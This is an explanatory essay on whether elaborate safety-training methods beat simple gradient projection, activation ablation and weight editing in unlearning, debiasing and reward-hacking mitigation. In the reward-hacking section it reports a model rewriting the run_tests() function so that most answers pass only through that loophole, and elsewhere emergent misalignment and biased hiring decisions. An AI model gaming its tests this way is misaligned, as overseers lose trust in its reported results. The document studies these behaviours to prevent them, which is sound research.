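# When complex safety training methods fail to beat simple gradient projection

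## Safety training, simple baselines and the question of what causes a gain

Safety training, broadly, covers the methods developers use to change an AI model so that it lacks some dangerous knowledge, ignores some attribute of the people it judges, or stops cheating at its task. Many of these methods are elaborate, adding terms to the training objective, a second network, or dozens of rounds of correction. For many of the same jobs, developers can use a much simpler method, which is to find one direction in the model's numbers that represents the unwanted thing and subtract it. In some published comparisons the elaborate method does no better than subtraction, and in others it does clearly better. Showing that a method works doesn't show that it works for the reason given in its paper.

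### Gradients, steps and seeds

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, plus a fixed recipe for turning text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the numbers. A loss function scores how bad the model's output is on some examples. The gradient is a second list, as long as the first, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the matching parameter went up slightly. One training step moves every parameter a little way against its entry:

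new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

If a toy model has parameters (2, 5), a gradient of (3, −1) and a learning rate of 0.1, one training step changes the parameters to (1.7, 5.1). Real models have billions of parameters and go through hundreds or thousands of steps. Fine-tuning is the same procedure starting from an already trained model, usually with far fewer examples and a narrower purpose.

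Chance affects training at several points. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) mentions two of them, the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. A single number, the seed, fixes these random choices, so two runs that differ only in seed end with somewhat different weights. The two models' behaviour may differ slightly or a lot, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

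Fine-tuning all the parameters of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, so many experiments in this field train only a small addition to the weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed this method, which freezes the original weights. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The narrow dimension they share is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter for it holds about 262,000, one sixty-fourth as many. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. Only A and B receive gradients, so a method that edits gradients acts only on the adapter.

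### Learning from relative rewards

Reinforcement learning can train a model on tasks that have no reference answer to imitate, only a way to score attempts. The model produces answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The most relevant variant here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a scorer gives each one a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly the next training step pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

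Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a programming problem. Four pass the tests and receive a reward of 1, and the other 12 receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all 16 had passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that GRPO runs often use many samples per prompt because an answer's advantage depends on the other answers to the same prompt.

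Here the reward comes only at the end, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If one of the four passing answers solved the problem and the other three gamed the test, all four still get an advantage of +1.73.

### A projection in one picture

A projection removes the part of a list of numbers that lies along a chosen direction and leaves the part at right angles to it unchanged. The shadow of a leaning stick on level ground is similar: when the sun is directly overhead, the shadow has the same horizontal reach as the stick but none of its height.

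A direction can be removed from gradients, activations or weights, and a result for one does not automatically carry over to another. Gradient projection changes the gradient during training. In the toy model above, if the first coordinate is the unwanted direction, the gradient (3, −1) becomes (0, −1), and the step leaves the first parameter at 2. Activation ablation changes the finished model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes afresh for each input. Weight editing changes the weights once, permanently. Authors sometimes call any of these "projection", but few studies test elaborate methods against gradient projection in particular.

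### Three tasks

**Unlearning** aims to remove knowledge from a trained model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, as a stand-in for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Each question has four choices, so a model without this knowledge scores about 25%. Li, Pan and colleagues want a model to lose expert-level virology, such as reverse genetics (protocols for reconstructing viruses), but keep basic biology, such as the fact that mitochondria power the cell. The developer therefore needs forget data, whose influence should be removed, and retain data, on which performance should stay the same.

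Researchers disagree about whether this should be called "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term for deleting the influence of a precisely specified set of training examples. Success would mean that the model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without those examples. In their view, WMDP measures suppressed capability. Triantafillou and colleagues call the deletion of specific examples "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, of which the examples are only a sample. The distinction matters in practice because a model that refuses every question about viruses can do very well on a test that counts missing answers as successes, yet may be nothing like a model that never read about viruses.

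**Debiasing** aims to stop a model from using a protected attribute such as gender or race. The classic case is debiasing word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language systems use to represent words. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) found in *Null It Out* that a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers, could tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. They then repeatedly trained a classifier and projected out the information it used. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%, about chance. The method was designed to remove only information that a linear classifier can use, and a small neural network could still recover gender 85% of the time.

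The same idea carries over to current models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked commercial and open models to screen job candidates. When the prompts included realistic details about the company, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Telling the models not to discriminate did not prevent this. In the open models, moving each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along the race and gender directions brought the gap below 2.5% in every case. Karvonen and Marks chose this over deleting the directions because deletion badly damaged some models and left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers.

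Reward-hacking mitigation aims to stop a model from earning reward through a loophole. *Steering RL Training*, an open experiment, rewarded the small model Qwen3-4B for solving programming problems, but the model could also overwrite `run_tests()`, the function that checked its code. Before training, it did this or tried to on 0.09% of problems. After 200 GRPO steps with a rank-32 adapter and 16 answers per prompt, about 79% of its answers passed only because of the loophole. This share is called the hack rate, and a successful intervention lowers it while still letting the model learn to program.

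### Baselines and controls

A baseline is a rival method used to test whether a new method is worth having. The test works only if both methods get the same data, information and amount of tuning. If the new method uses labelled examples of reward hacking, the baseline should have them too.

A control is the new method with one ingredient removed or changed, used to test whether that ingredient produces the gain. Ravfogel and colleagues give an example. Earlier work had removed a few hand-picked gender directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", whereas they removed many directions found by training classifiers. Any improvement might have come only from removing more directions, so they compared the two approaches with ten directions removed in each. A linear classifier could still identify a word's gender bias 54.4% of the time after the learned directions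 were removed, compared with 80.7% for the hand-picked ones. The number of directions cannot explain this difference because it was the same in both cases, but the way they were chosen can.

The word "baseline" means different things in these papers. In *DeepSeekMath* it is the group's mean reward, which GRPO subtracts from each reward. In *Steering RL Training* the "RL baseline" is a model trained in an environment without the loophole, so it is a target rather than a competing method. The "no intervention" run, which leaves the loophole open and does nothing about it, is closer to a control.

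### Two precedents from outside safety

The same problem has already come up in other parts of machine learning. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce images using two competing networks, one that makes pictures and one that tries to tell them from real ones. Many variants followed the original 2014 design, each with a new loss function and usually a theoretical argument for it. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions using essentially the same network architecture. It tried 100 settings of the hyperparameters (the adjustable training choices) for each version on each of four image collections, then retrained the best setting in each case with 50 different seeds.

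No GAN variant consistently beat the others or the non-saturating loss from the original GAN paper. A supposedly worse method with a large tuning budget could overtake a better one with a small budget. The results do not support the stronger claim that the methods are equal. On a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, WGAN-GP scored 30.0 on celebrity faces and the original loss scored 55.0. On handwritten digits, WGAN-GP scored 20.3 and the original scored 6.8. An author could therefore have made either method look better by choosing the dataset. Scores also varied with the random seed. One variant averaged 87.1 on a collection of small photographs, with a standard deviation of 47.5.

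The second case is metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that a search can find them. By 2019, papers in the field were reporting accuracies more than double those of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) investigated the source of this improvement in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. Some of it came from better networks. For example, one widely cited 2017 paper used a stronger image model than its competitors had. Some came from choosing settings by their score on the test data, and some came from weak baselines. A 2016 implementation of the older losses had used only a small fraction of the available image pairs and had set one important constant to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers copied the resulting low scores without rerunning the old methods.

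Musgrave and colleagues then gave every loss the same network, the same automated search for settings and ten training runs. Under these conditions, results barely improved from the older losses to the newer ones. In one test on bird photographs, the contrastive loss came first, at 68.1%, ahead of every loss from 2019. On photographs of cars, the better new losses kept a lead of a few points, so there had been some progress, but only a small fraction of what the papers reported.

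### What a tie leaves open

Musgrave and colleagues argue that if a paper explains why its method performs better, and the method does not perform better, the explanation must be wrong too. This is hard to dispute when the explanation is of a gain, but it does not show that the ingredient credited with the gain has no effect.

Suppose an elaborate unlearning method and a one-direction projection bring a model to the same score on hazardous questions and reduce its other capabilities equally. A developer who cares only about that score can choose the simpler method. But the tie alone doesn't show what the elaborate method's special ingredient contributes, because several explanations fit it. The ingredient may have no effect, and the whole gain may come from a part the method shares with the projection. The ingredient may work as described but produce the same score through a different mechanism.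 The test may be too coarse, since two models that score 25% on a four-choice exam can differ greatly in what an attacker could still get out of them. Or, if each method was run only three times, noise may hide a real difference.

The question of what causes a gain has already come up with repeated projection. The control with ten directions showed that learned directions beat hand-picked ones, but left open whether 35 rounds of them are necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds do. The extra rounds did have other effects, but it took further experiments to trace these to the dimensions lost along the way rather than to subtler traces of gender that the single projection had missed.

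## How projection and erasure work

The single projection that hides gender from linear classifiers uses the same arithmetic as each of the 35 rounds in the older method. The arithmetic starts with a vector (a list of numbers) and a direction v of length 1. Their dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, is the distance the vector extends along v. Subtracting v multiplied by that distance leaves a vector with nothing along v.

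### One formula in three places

Gradient projection changes the training gradient g before it reaches the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes:

g' = g − (g·v)v

Take g = (3, 4, 0) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8, so the part to subtract is 1.8v = (1.08, 0, 1.44). That leaves g' = (1.92, 4, −1.44), whose dot product with v is zero. The gradient's length falls from 5 to about 4.66. The projection changes the third entry from 0 to −1.44, so removing a direction that mixes several parameters can change a parameter that the original gradient would not have changed.

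Activation ablation applies the same formula to h, the activations at some point inside the running model:

h' = h − (h·v)v

The subtraction leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it has to happen every time the model runs. The usual method, described in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), repeats it at every layer and every token. It must be repeated because each layer of a language model adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream, and a later layer can add back what an earlier subtraction removed. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore removes its direction at three points in each layer.

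Weight editing removes the direction from a weight matrix W:

W' = W − v(vᵀW) = (I − vvᵀ)W

Here vᵀ is v written as a row, and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. For any input x, the edited matrix gives W'x = Wx − (v·Wx)v, which is the old output with v ablated. Editing every matrix and constant that writes to the residual stream would therefore have the same effect as ablating v throughout the model. Published edits are often narrower. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) made a model less toxic by editing one matrix in each feed-forward block from the middle layers upwards, so the attention layers could still write along the removed directions.

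The three formulas look alike, but v in the first belongs to a different space than v in the other two. In GPT-2 medium, an activation has 1,024 entries and a full gradient has about 355 million, so using a direction from one space in the formula for the other requires a rule for converting it.

### Several directions, and the opposite rule

A concept may take up more than one direction. Put k directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another, into the columns of a matrix M. The projection becomes:

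g' = g − MMᵀg

Mᵀg is the list of k dot products, and multiplying by M turns that list back into a vector. The directions need to be at right angles to each other because the formula would otherwise subtract any overlap between two of them twice.

Removal can also be partial. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (Saha and Roy, 2023) uses g' = g − MΛMᵀg, where Λ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each direction. A value of 1 removes the gradient's component along that direction, and 0.3 leaves 70% of it.

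The opposite rule keeps only the part of the gradient inside a trusted subspace (the set of all combinations of the chosen directions) and discards the rest:

g' = MMᵀg

In the worked example, the trusted-subspace rule keeps (1.08, 0, 1.44), which has a length of 1.8. The rule is much stricter than removal because it allows learning only along directions that someone has already approved, whereas removal blocks learning only along a few known directions. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with weights that reflect each direction's importance and sum to 1. Ten equally important directions would each keep a tenth of their gradient, so the method shrinks the gradient as well as turning it, and the slower learning alone can be mistaken for prevention.

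The gradient G of a weight matrix is also a matrix, so "one direction" is ambiguous. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) removes a single input–output pattern by subtracting (uᵀGv)uvᵀ from G, where v is the input direction and u is the output direction. Deng and colleagues project on the output side only, so one of their directions covers all output along u, whatever the input. Both methods can be called "rank-1 projection", but in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix the first affects one of 16.8 million independent ways to change the weights, and the second affects 4,096 of them.

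### Finding the direction

The simplest estimate of a concept's direction is a difference of means. A researcher collects examples with and without the concept, runs them through the model, averages the activations of each set, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1. This requires a label for every example but no training or gradients.

The difference of means can be fairly stable even with little data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used it to estimate a direction for one unwanted behaviour from each half of a small dataset, and the two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction from ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear predictor, separated new examples about as well, but its two estimates had a similarity of only 0.29. So a direction can be good at detecting a behaviour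 without being a reliable choice of what to remove.

Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds them by breaking a matrix into simple patterns, strongest first. Uppaal and colleagues took 500 pairs of toxic and harmless texts, subtracted one text's activations from the other's in each pair, and applied SVD to the differences. In GPT-2, the first two directions corresponded to swear words and the next two to topics such as politics. The method needs matched pairs, but it hardly matters which text in a pair is labeled toxic, because reversing a difference leaves it on the same line. The edit worked almost as well with half the labels wrong. The same error would mostly cancel out a difference of means.

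The strongest pattern may be one the model needs, though. In the raw differences, it matched the average activation of ordinary text, which the model relies on for common words and punctuation. Uppaal and colleagues therefore protected that direction before running the SVD. Their edit cut toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 29.7 to 32.5. Without this protection, toxicity fell to 9.9%, which looks better on the toxicity score alone, but perplexity reached 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

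A third source is a weight change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues study fine-tuning data that teaches something unwanted along with the task. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tune once without protection and take the leading SVD pattern of each weight matrix's change. They discard that model and train again from the start, projecting the pattern out of every gradient. This needs no labels but requires a second training run.

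Their reason for expecting the leading pattern to be the unwanted one is that every example pushes the model towards the same persona, while the task itself varies from example to example. Pushes in the same direction add up, and varied ones spread out. Under their assumptions, the match between the estimated and true patterns (1 is perfect) is at least

1 − 2m/(a√r) − a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows

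where a is the average strength of the persona's push, m is the size of the average task gradient, and r is the number of roughly equal patterns that make up the task. If a is ten times m and r is 25, the bound is 0.96 before sampling error. If the persona is not the stronger signal, the bound says nothing.

In the medical-advice experiment, the leading pattern accounted for 60.2% of the variance in the weight change and was on average 2.3 times as strong as the next. One pattern therefore dominates, but it could in principle be something harmless that all the examples share, such as their format. The behavioural evidence is stronger. In the insecure-code experiment, projecting the pattern out eliminated the measured misalignment, and the model still wrote vulnerable code on 92.3% of the test prompts, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

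Deng and colleagues use the same calculation for the opposite purpose, to find directions to keep. They apply SVD to the weight change from a few supervised training steps on clean data. This requires a dataset that someone can confirm is clean.

Finally, labelled examples can supply directions in gradient space directly. For unlearning, the developer computes the gradient of the loss on retain data and projects it out of the forget gradient. The retain data must be available throughout training because this gradient changes as the model does. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) projects out the gradient of each example in the retain batch, whereas earlier methods projected out only the batch's average gradient.

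A layer's gradient is built from the layer's inputs, so instead of keeping old data, Saha and Roy run SVD on the inputs from about 100 examples of each old task and store the leading directions. If a weight change has no component along an old input, the layer's output for that input stays unchanged. The method protects only the stored directions. In one experiment, these initially had to account for at least 97% of the squared size of the sampled inputs, which left up to 3% unprotected.

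### The first-order guarantee

Projection comes with a mathematical promise when the removed direction is the gradient of a loss. Let L be the loss on the retain data, q its gradient at the current parameters θ, and g' the forget gradient after projecting out q. A step of size η changes the retain loss as follows, in an expansion that *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives for unlearning:

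L(θ − ηg') = L(θ) − η(q·g') + ½η² g'ᵀHg' + smaller terms

The matrix H describes curvature, or how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The projection makes q·g' zero, so the term proportional to η disappears and the leading remaining term is proportional to η². Halving the step size η cuts that term to a quarter.

A small enough step along g' also still lowers the loss that produced g, because g·g' equals the squared length of g' and so can't be negative. In the worked example, that loss falls at a rate of 21.76 per unit of step size instead of 25. *ONG* (2025) cites the same property to support projection methods for learning several tasks in turn.

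The guarantee holds only for the gradient of a particular loss at the current parameters, so it doesn't apply to a difference of means between activations. It also covers only the average over the retain examples used, so one example can get worse while another improves. If the retain loss is already at a minimum, q is zero, so there is no first-order harm to prevent and all the damage comes from curvature. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) measures retained behaviour by how far the model's predictions have moved from a reference model's. When the reference is the starting model, the gradient of that measure is zero at the first step, so the projection has no effect until the model has moved.

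### Origins in continual learning

The idea of checking a new gradient against old ones comes from continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which stores a few examples from each old task and, at every step, uses them to compute that task's gradient. If the new gradient's dot product with every old gradient is zero or positive, GEM uses the new gradient unchanged, because the step shouldn't raise the old losses to first order. Otherwise, GEM finds the closest gradient that meets this condition by solving a small optimisation problem with one variable per old task.

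On 20 tasks of recognising handwritten digits, each at a different rotation, GEM reached an average accuracy of 86% after one pass through the data, compared with 53% for the same network without protection. On a set of photographs, increasing the number of stored examples from 200 to 5,120 raised GEM's accuracy from 48.7% to 65.4%.

Computing a gradient for every old task is expensive. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced them with a single reference gradient, q, from a random batch of stored examples. If g·q is negative, A-GEM uses

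g' = g − (g·q / q·q)q

Dividing by q·q means q doesn't need to have length 1. A-GEM is much faster than GEM, but it protects only the average loss across old tasks, so one old task can get worse while the others improve.

Both methods project only when the gradients conflict. With g = (3, 4, 0) and q = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the dot product is positive and A-GEM changes nothing, because the step already helps the old tasks. With q = (−0.6, 0, −0.8), the dot product is negative and A-GEM projects g to (1.92, 4, −1.44), as before. PCGrad later applied this rule to tasks learned at the same time. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) instead projects at every step, and it uses gradients of the network's outputs, which do not vanish when the old loss reaches its minimum.

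The conflict rule is still in use. *AEGIS* (2026) applies it when fine-tuning models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It checks each group of layers separately, because in a single dot product for the whole model, agreement in one layer can cancel out a conflict in another.

### How the guarantee fails

#### Curvature

The guarantee covers only one small step of training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies why harmless fine-tuning, for example on mathematics problems, can weaken a model's safety behaviour. It starts with the case that should be safest, where the first gradients are almost at right angles to the directions that safety depends on. Because the loss is curved, the gradient turns as the parameters move, and their drift into those directions grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. Damage grows with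 the square of the drift, and so with t⁴, which means that training for twice as long would multiply the damage by 16.

That result describes early training without projection, under idealised assumptions that include a starting model exactly optimal on safety. If plain gradient descent projects every step away from a fixed set of directions, the parameters never move along them. The remaining risk is that the set no longer includes every direction that matters for safety once the model has changed, or that the curvature terms from many steps add up.

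GEM's results fit this explanation. On the rotated digits, learning later tasks raised accuracy on earlier ones by 5 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 2 points after two passes. After five passes, it lowered accuracy on the earlier tasks by 2 points. Overfitting to the few stored examples could also explain the decline.

Conflict between gradients may not be the main cause of the damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning examples damaged safety to a similar degree whether they were chosen for the highest gradient scores, for the lowest, or at random. A projection that only removes conflicts would miss much of that harm.

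#### A wrong or incomplete direction

Suppose a model stores the same yes-or-no fact y in two places, with activations h = (y, y). A classifier trained to predict y may use only the first entry. Ablating the direction it uses gives (0, y), and the classifier fails, but a new one can recover y perfectly from the second entry. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses this example to explain a result from small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets. After removing one direction, Jiang trained a new classifier on the changed activations, and in 58 of 60 cases its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. In the bracket task, the ablation lowered the models' accuracy by nearly a third even though the information was still there, so a drop in performance is not evidence that a concept is gone.

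Removing directions until no linear classifier beats chance solves this problem, but only for linear classifiers. Two groups with the same average activation can still differ in how widely their activations spread. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that a classifier using squares and products of activations could recover a concept after simple projection and after LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear classifier can use while changing the representation as little as possible.

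In gradient projection, a model can still learn the same behaviour through other directions if the chosen direction is incomplete. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried a direction from a labelled difference of means in the insecure-code experiment. After one pass through the data, 0.6% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. After two passes, the figure was 3.3%, close to the 4.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that the model learned the same persona through new directions. With the direction from the weight change, the figure was 0.0% after both two and three passes.

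A direction can also be wrong because of a bug. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes an early experiment that estimated directions in a LoRA adapter with one seed and trained a second adapter with another. The two adapters started from different random values, so the same coordinates no longer meant the same thing. Only about 0.003% of the update's squared size lay in the target subspace, so the projection removed almost nothing. The final score alone could have suggested that projection doesn't work. The removed share is easy to log, and in the worked example it is 1.8²/5², or about 13%.

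#### Adam

The derivation above assumes that the step points along g', but Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, rescales the step. It keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides that parameter's step by the square root of the average, which shrinks the steps for parameters with large gradients relative to the others. This happens after the projection and can undo part of it. If Adam shrinks the third coordinate of (1.92, 4, −1.44) to a quarter, the step becomes (1.92, 4, −0.36). Its dot product with v is about 0.86, nearly half of the 1.8 that the projection removed.

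Saha and Roy trained a network on three Atari games in turn, for 10 million game steps each. When they passed projected gradients to Adam, the network forgot each old game as it learned the next, much like a network with no protection. They solved this by letting Adam compute its step first and then projecting that step. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* also projects the finished step.

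The leak is sometimes small. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues projected gradients before passing them to AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and then measured how much of each matrix's total change lay along the blocked pattern, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over 196 matrices was 0.718 without projection. With projection, the average was 0.015 and no matrix exceeded 0.061. Training was a single pass over 7,049 conversations, a much shorter run than the Atari experiment.

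Projecting the finished step restores the first-order guarantee for the retain loss, but the step may no longer lower the loss that the developer is training on. The step keeps the guarantee and still lowers the training loss if the projection uses Adam's scaling factors to define right angles. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* uses a projection of this general form, with a matrix H in place of the ordinary dot product.

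### Blocking new learning and removing old knowledge

Gradient projection controls how the parameters change but doesn't alter their starting values. In the earlier toy model, it left the first parameter at 2, whereas projecting the parameters themselves would have turned (2, 5) into (0, 5).

The same holds for a full weight matrix. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measure how much of their unwanted pattern a matrix W contains with the number uᵀWv. The projected gradient G' satisfies uᵀG'v = 0, so after a plain gradient step

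uᵀ(W − ηG')v = uᵀWv

Fine-tuning leaves unchanged whatever the model already had along that pattern. The researchers regard this as an advantage, because the original model may use the pattern for legitimate purposes.

How much gradient projection helps depends on whether the task is to block new behaviour or remove existing knowledge. The model in *Steering RL Training* almost never used the loophole before training, so nearly all of its later hacking was new behaviour that gradient projection could in principle block. In unlearning, dangerous virology knowledge is already in the weights at the start, so projecting a "virology direction" out of later gradients would preserve that knowledge along with everything else. Gradient projection therefore usually has a supporting role in unlearning. A separate forget loss is used to remove the knowledge, while the projection limits damage to performance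 on the retain data.

Activation ablation and weight editing affect both existing and newly learned knowledge along the direction. This makes them possible tools for erasing existing knowledge, but they also remove legitimate uses of it. Fel and colleagues distinguish between a model that represents a concept and one that relies on it for a decision. For example, a résumé screener may represent an applicant's gender without using it to compute the score. Ablation can't stop the screener from using gender without also removing its representation of gender.

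Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared the approaches on a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on subtly bad medical advice. They wanted the model to learn its training task, giving such advice on medical questions, without misbehaving elsewhere. All three interventions used directions from the weight change of an unprotected run.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Adherence to the medical task (0–5) |
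|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Gradient projection | 0.5% | 2.28 |
| Activation ablation during training | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Activation ablation after training | 0.3% | 1.18 |

Ablation after training gave the lowest misalignment but halved adherence, and the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 under gradient projection. Ablation would produce this pattern if it removed the persona everywhere, including where the task needs it. The evidence for gradient projection over ablation during training is weaker, because their misalignment rates differ by only about six answers in 800 and ablation during training scored higher on the medical task. Ablation during training also projects gradients to some extent, because the error signal passes back through the same subtraction and loses its component along v. The two methods also differed in coverage,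 with gradient projection acting on all 196 adapted matrices and ablation during training on only 10 of the 28 layers.

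## Debiasing: one projection against repeated or adversarial removal

The case for a single projection is strongest in debiasing, because part of it is a theorem. If the protected attribute has two values, removing one well-chosen direction hides the attribute from linear predictors. Several elaborate methods came before that result, and some remove a hundred directions or more. All the erasure methods compared here edit representations, meaning word vectors or a model's activations, rather than projecting training gradients.

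### Three elaborate methods

Adversarial training changes the model itself. The main network turns a text into a representation and uses it to predict, for example, a person's profession. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict gender from the same representation. Each training step updates the adversary to predict gender better, and updates the main network to predict profession better while making the adversary's predictions worse. Developers often do this with a gradient reversal layer between the two networks, which passes the representation forward unchanged and flips the sign of the adversary's gradient on the way back. Training appears to have succeeded when the adversary does no better than chance, but Ravfogel and colleagues note that a new classifier with the same architecture can often still recover the attribute.

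Ravfogel and colleagues' method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), leaves the trained network unchanged. Each round trains a new linear classifier to predict the attribute, then projects the classifier's weights out of every vector. The rounds stop when no new classifier beats guessing the most common class. Each round removes one dimension for a two-valued attribute and can remove several for an attribute with more values. To debias a whole network, the developer applies INLP to the last hidden layer and retrains only the final linear layer. Ravfogel and colleagues attributed the need for so many rounds to gender occupying dozens to hundreds of directions.

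Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, replaced the rounds with a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection P that removes k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of the total loss when θ·Px predicts the attribute

INLP removes whichever direction the current classifier uses, whereas the adversarial game is a search for the directions whose removal most harms the best possible classifier. Searching over projections is hard because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the practical version, R-LACE, also allows matrices that partially remove a direction. It alternates gradient steps on the classifier's parameters θ and the matrix P, and moves P back into the allowed set after each step on P.

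### Why one direction is enough

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* introduced the simple alternative, mean projection, which removes the difference between the two groups' means with a single projection. *LEACE* (2023) proves in general that this works.

Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the two group means, and let a linear predictor give each vector x the score w·x + b. Suppose its loss is convex in the score, as the usual losses for training linear classifiers are. Then, by Jensen's inequality, the average loss in group z is at least the loss at that group's average score, w·μ_z + b.

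If both groups have the same mean μ, they also have the same average score, c = w·μ + b. With p as the share of examples in group 1,

average loss ≥ (1 − p) × loss(c, 0) + p × loss(c, 1)

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that always outputs c, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant one.

One projection makes the means equal. Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the means, and let v = δ/|δ|. Projecting out v changes the difference to δ − (δ·v)v, which is zero.

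Conversely, if the means differ, the gradient of the log loss with respect to w at the best constant predictor is p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁). This isn't zero, so a small change in w lowers the loss. Linear erasure therefore requires equal means and nothing more. For an attribute with k values, this means removing at most k − 1 directions.

INLP needs more than one projection because a direction that predicts an attribute well generally differs from the one that must be removed. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* had already shown this for linear regression, where the best direction to remove is the covariance between the vectors and the attribute. For a two-valued attribute, this is the direction of the difference between the two groups' mean vectors.

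The theorem applies only to convex losses, which do not include accuracy. For example, if group A is at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and group B is at 0, 0 and 0, the means coincide, yet a cut at −0.5 labels five of the six points correctly. Outliers can therefore leave groups mostly separable after mean projection, although a classifier trained on log loss would not find this cut. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* proposes a version that uses a multidimensional median and guarantees a minimum number of misclassifications, but recommends the mean because the median takes too much computation in hundreds of dimensions. The theorem also covers only the data used to compute the means. On new vectors, some difference between the group means remains, and it shrinks as the sample grows relative to the number of dimensions.

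### A two-dimensional example

*LEACE* gives an example with four equally common points. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have the attribute, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) lack it. The first coordinate is useful information unrelated to the attribute. The second coordinate equals the first plus 1 for points with the attribute, and the first minus 1 for points without it.

The group means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero. Each group then consists of the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the two groups can't be told apart.

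INLP starts with the best classifier instead. Since x₂ − x₁ predicts the attribute perfectly, the first round projects out the direction (−1, 1)/√2. The points with the attribute move to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the others move to (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The means still differ, and a new classifier can get three of the four points right. A second round then sends every point to (0, 0), which erases both the attribute and the useful first coordinate.

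The LEACE method makes the smallest change that equalises the means. For a two-valued attribute, with overall mean μ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ (which records how the entries vary together), it is

x' = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Like mean projection, LEACE moves each vector along δ, but the fraction uses correlations between the entries to set the distance. In the example, the formula turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁). The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection.

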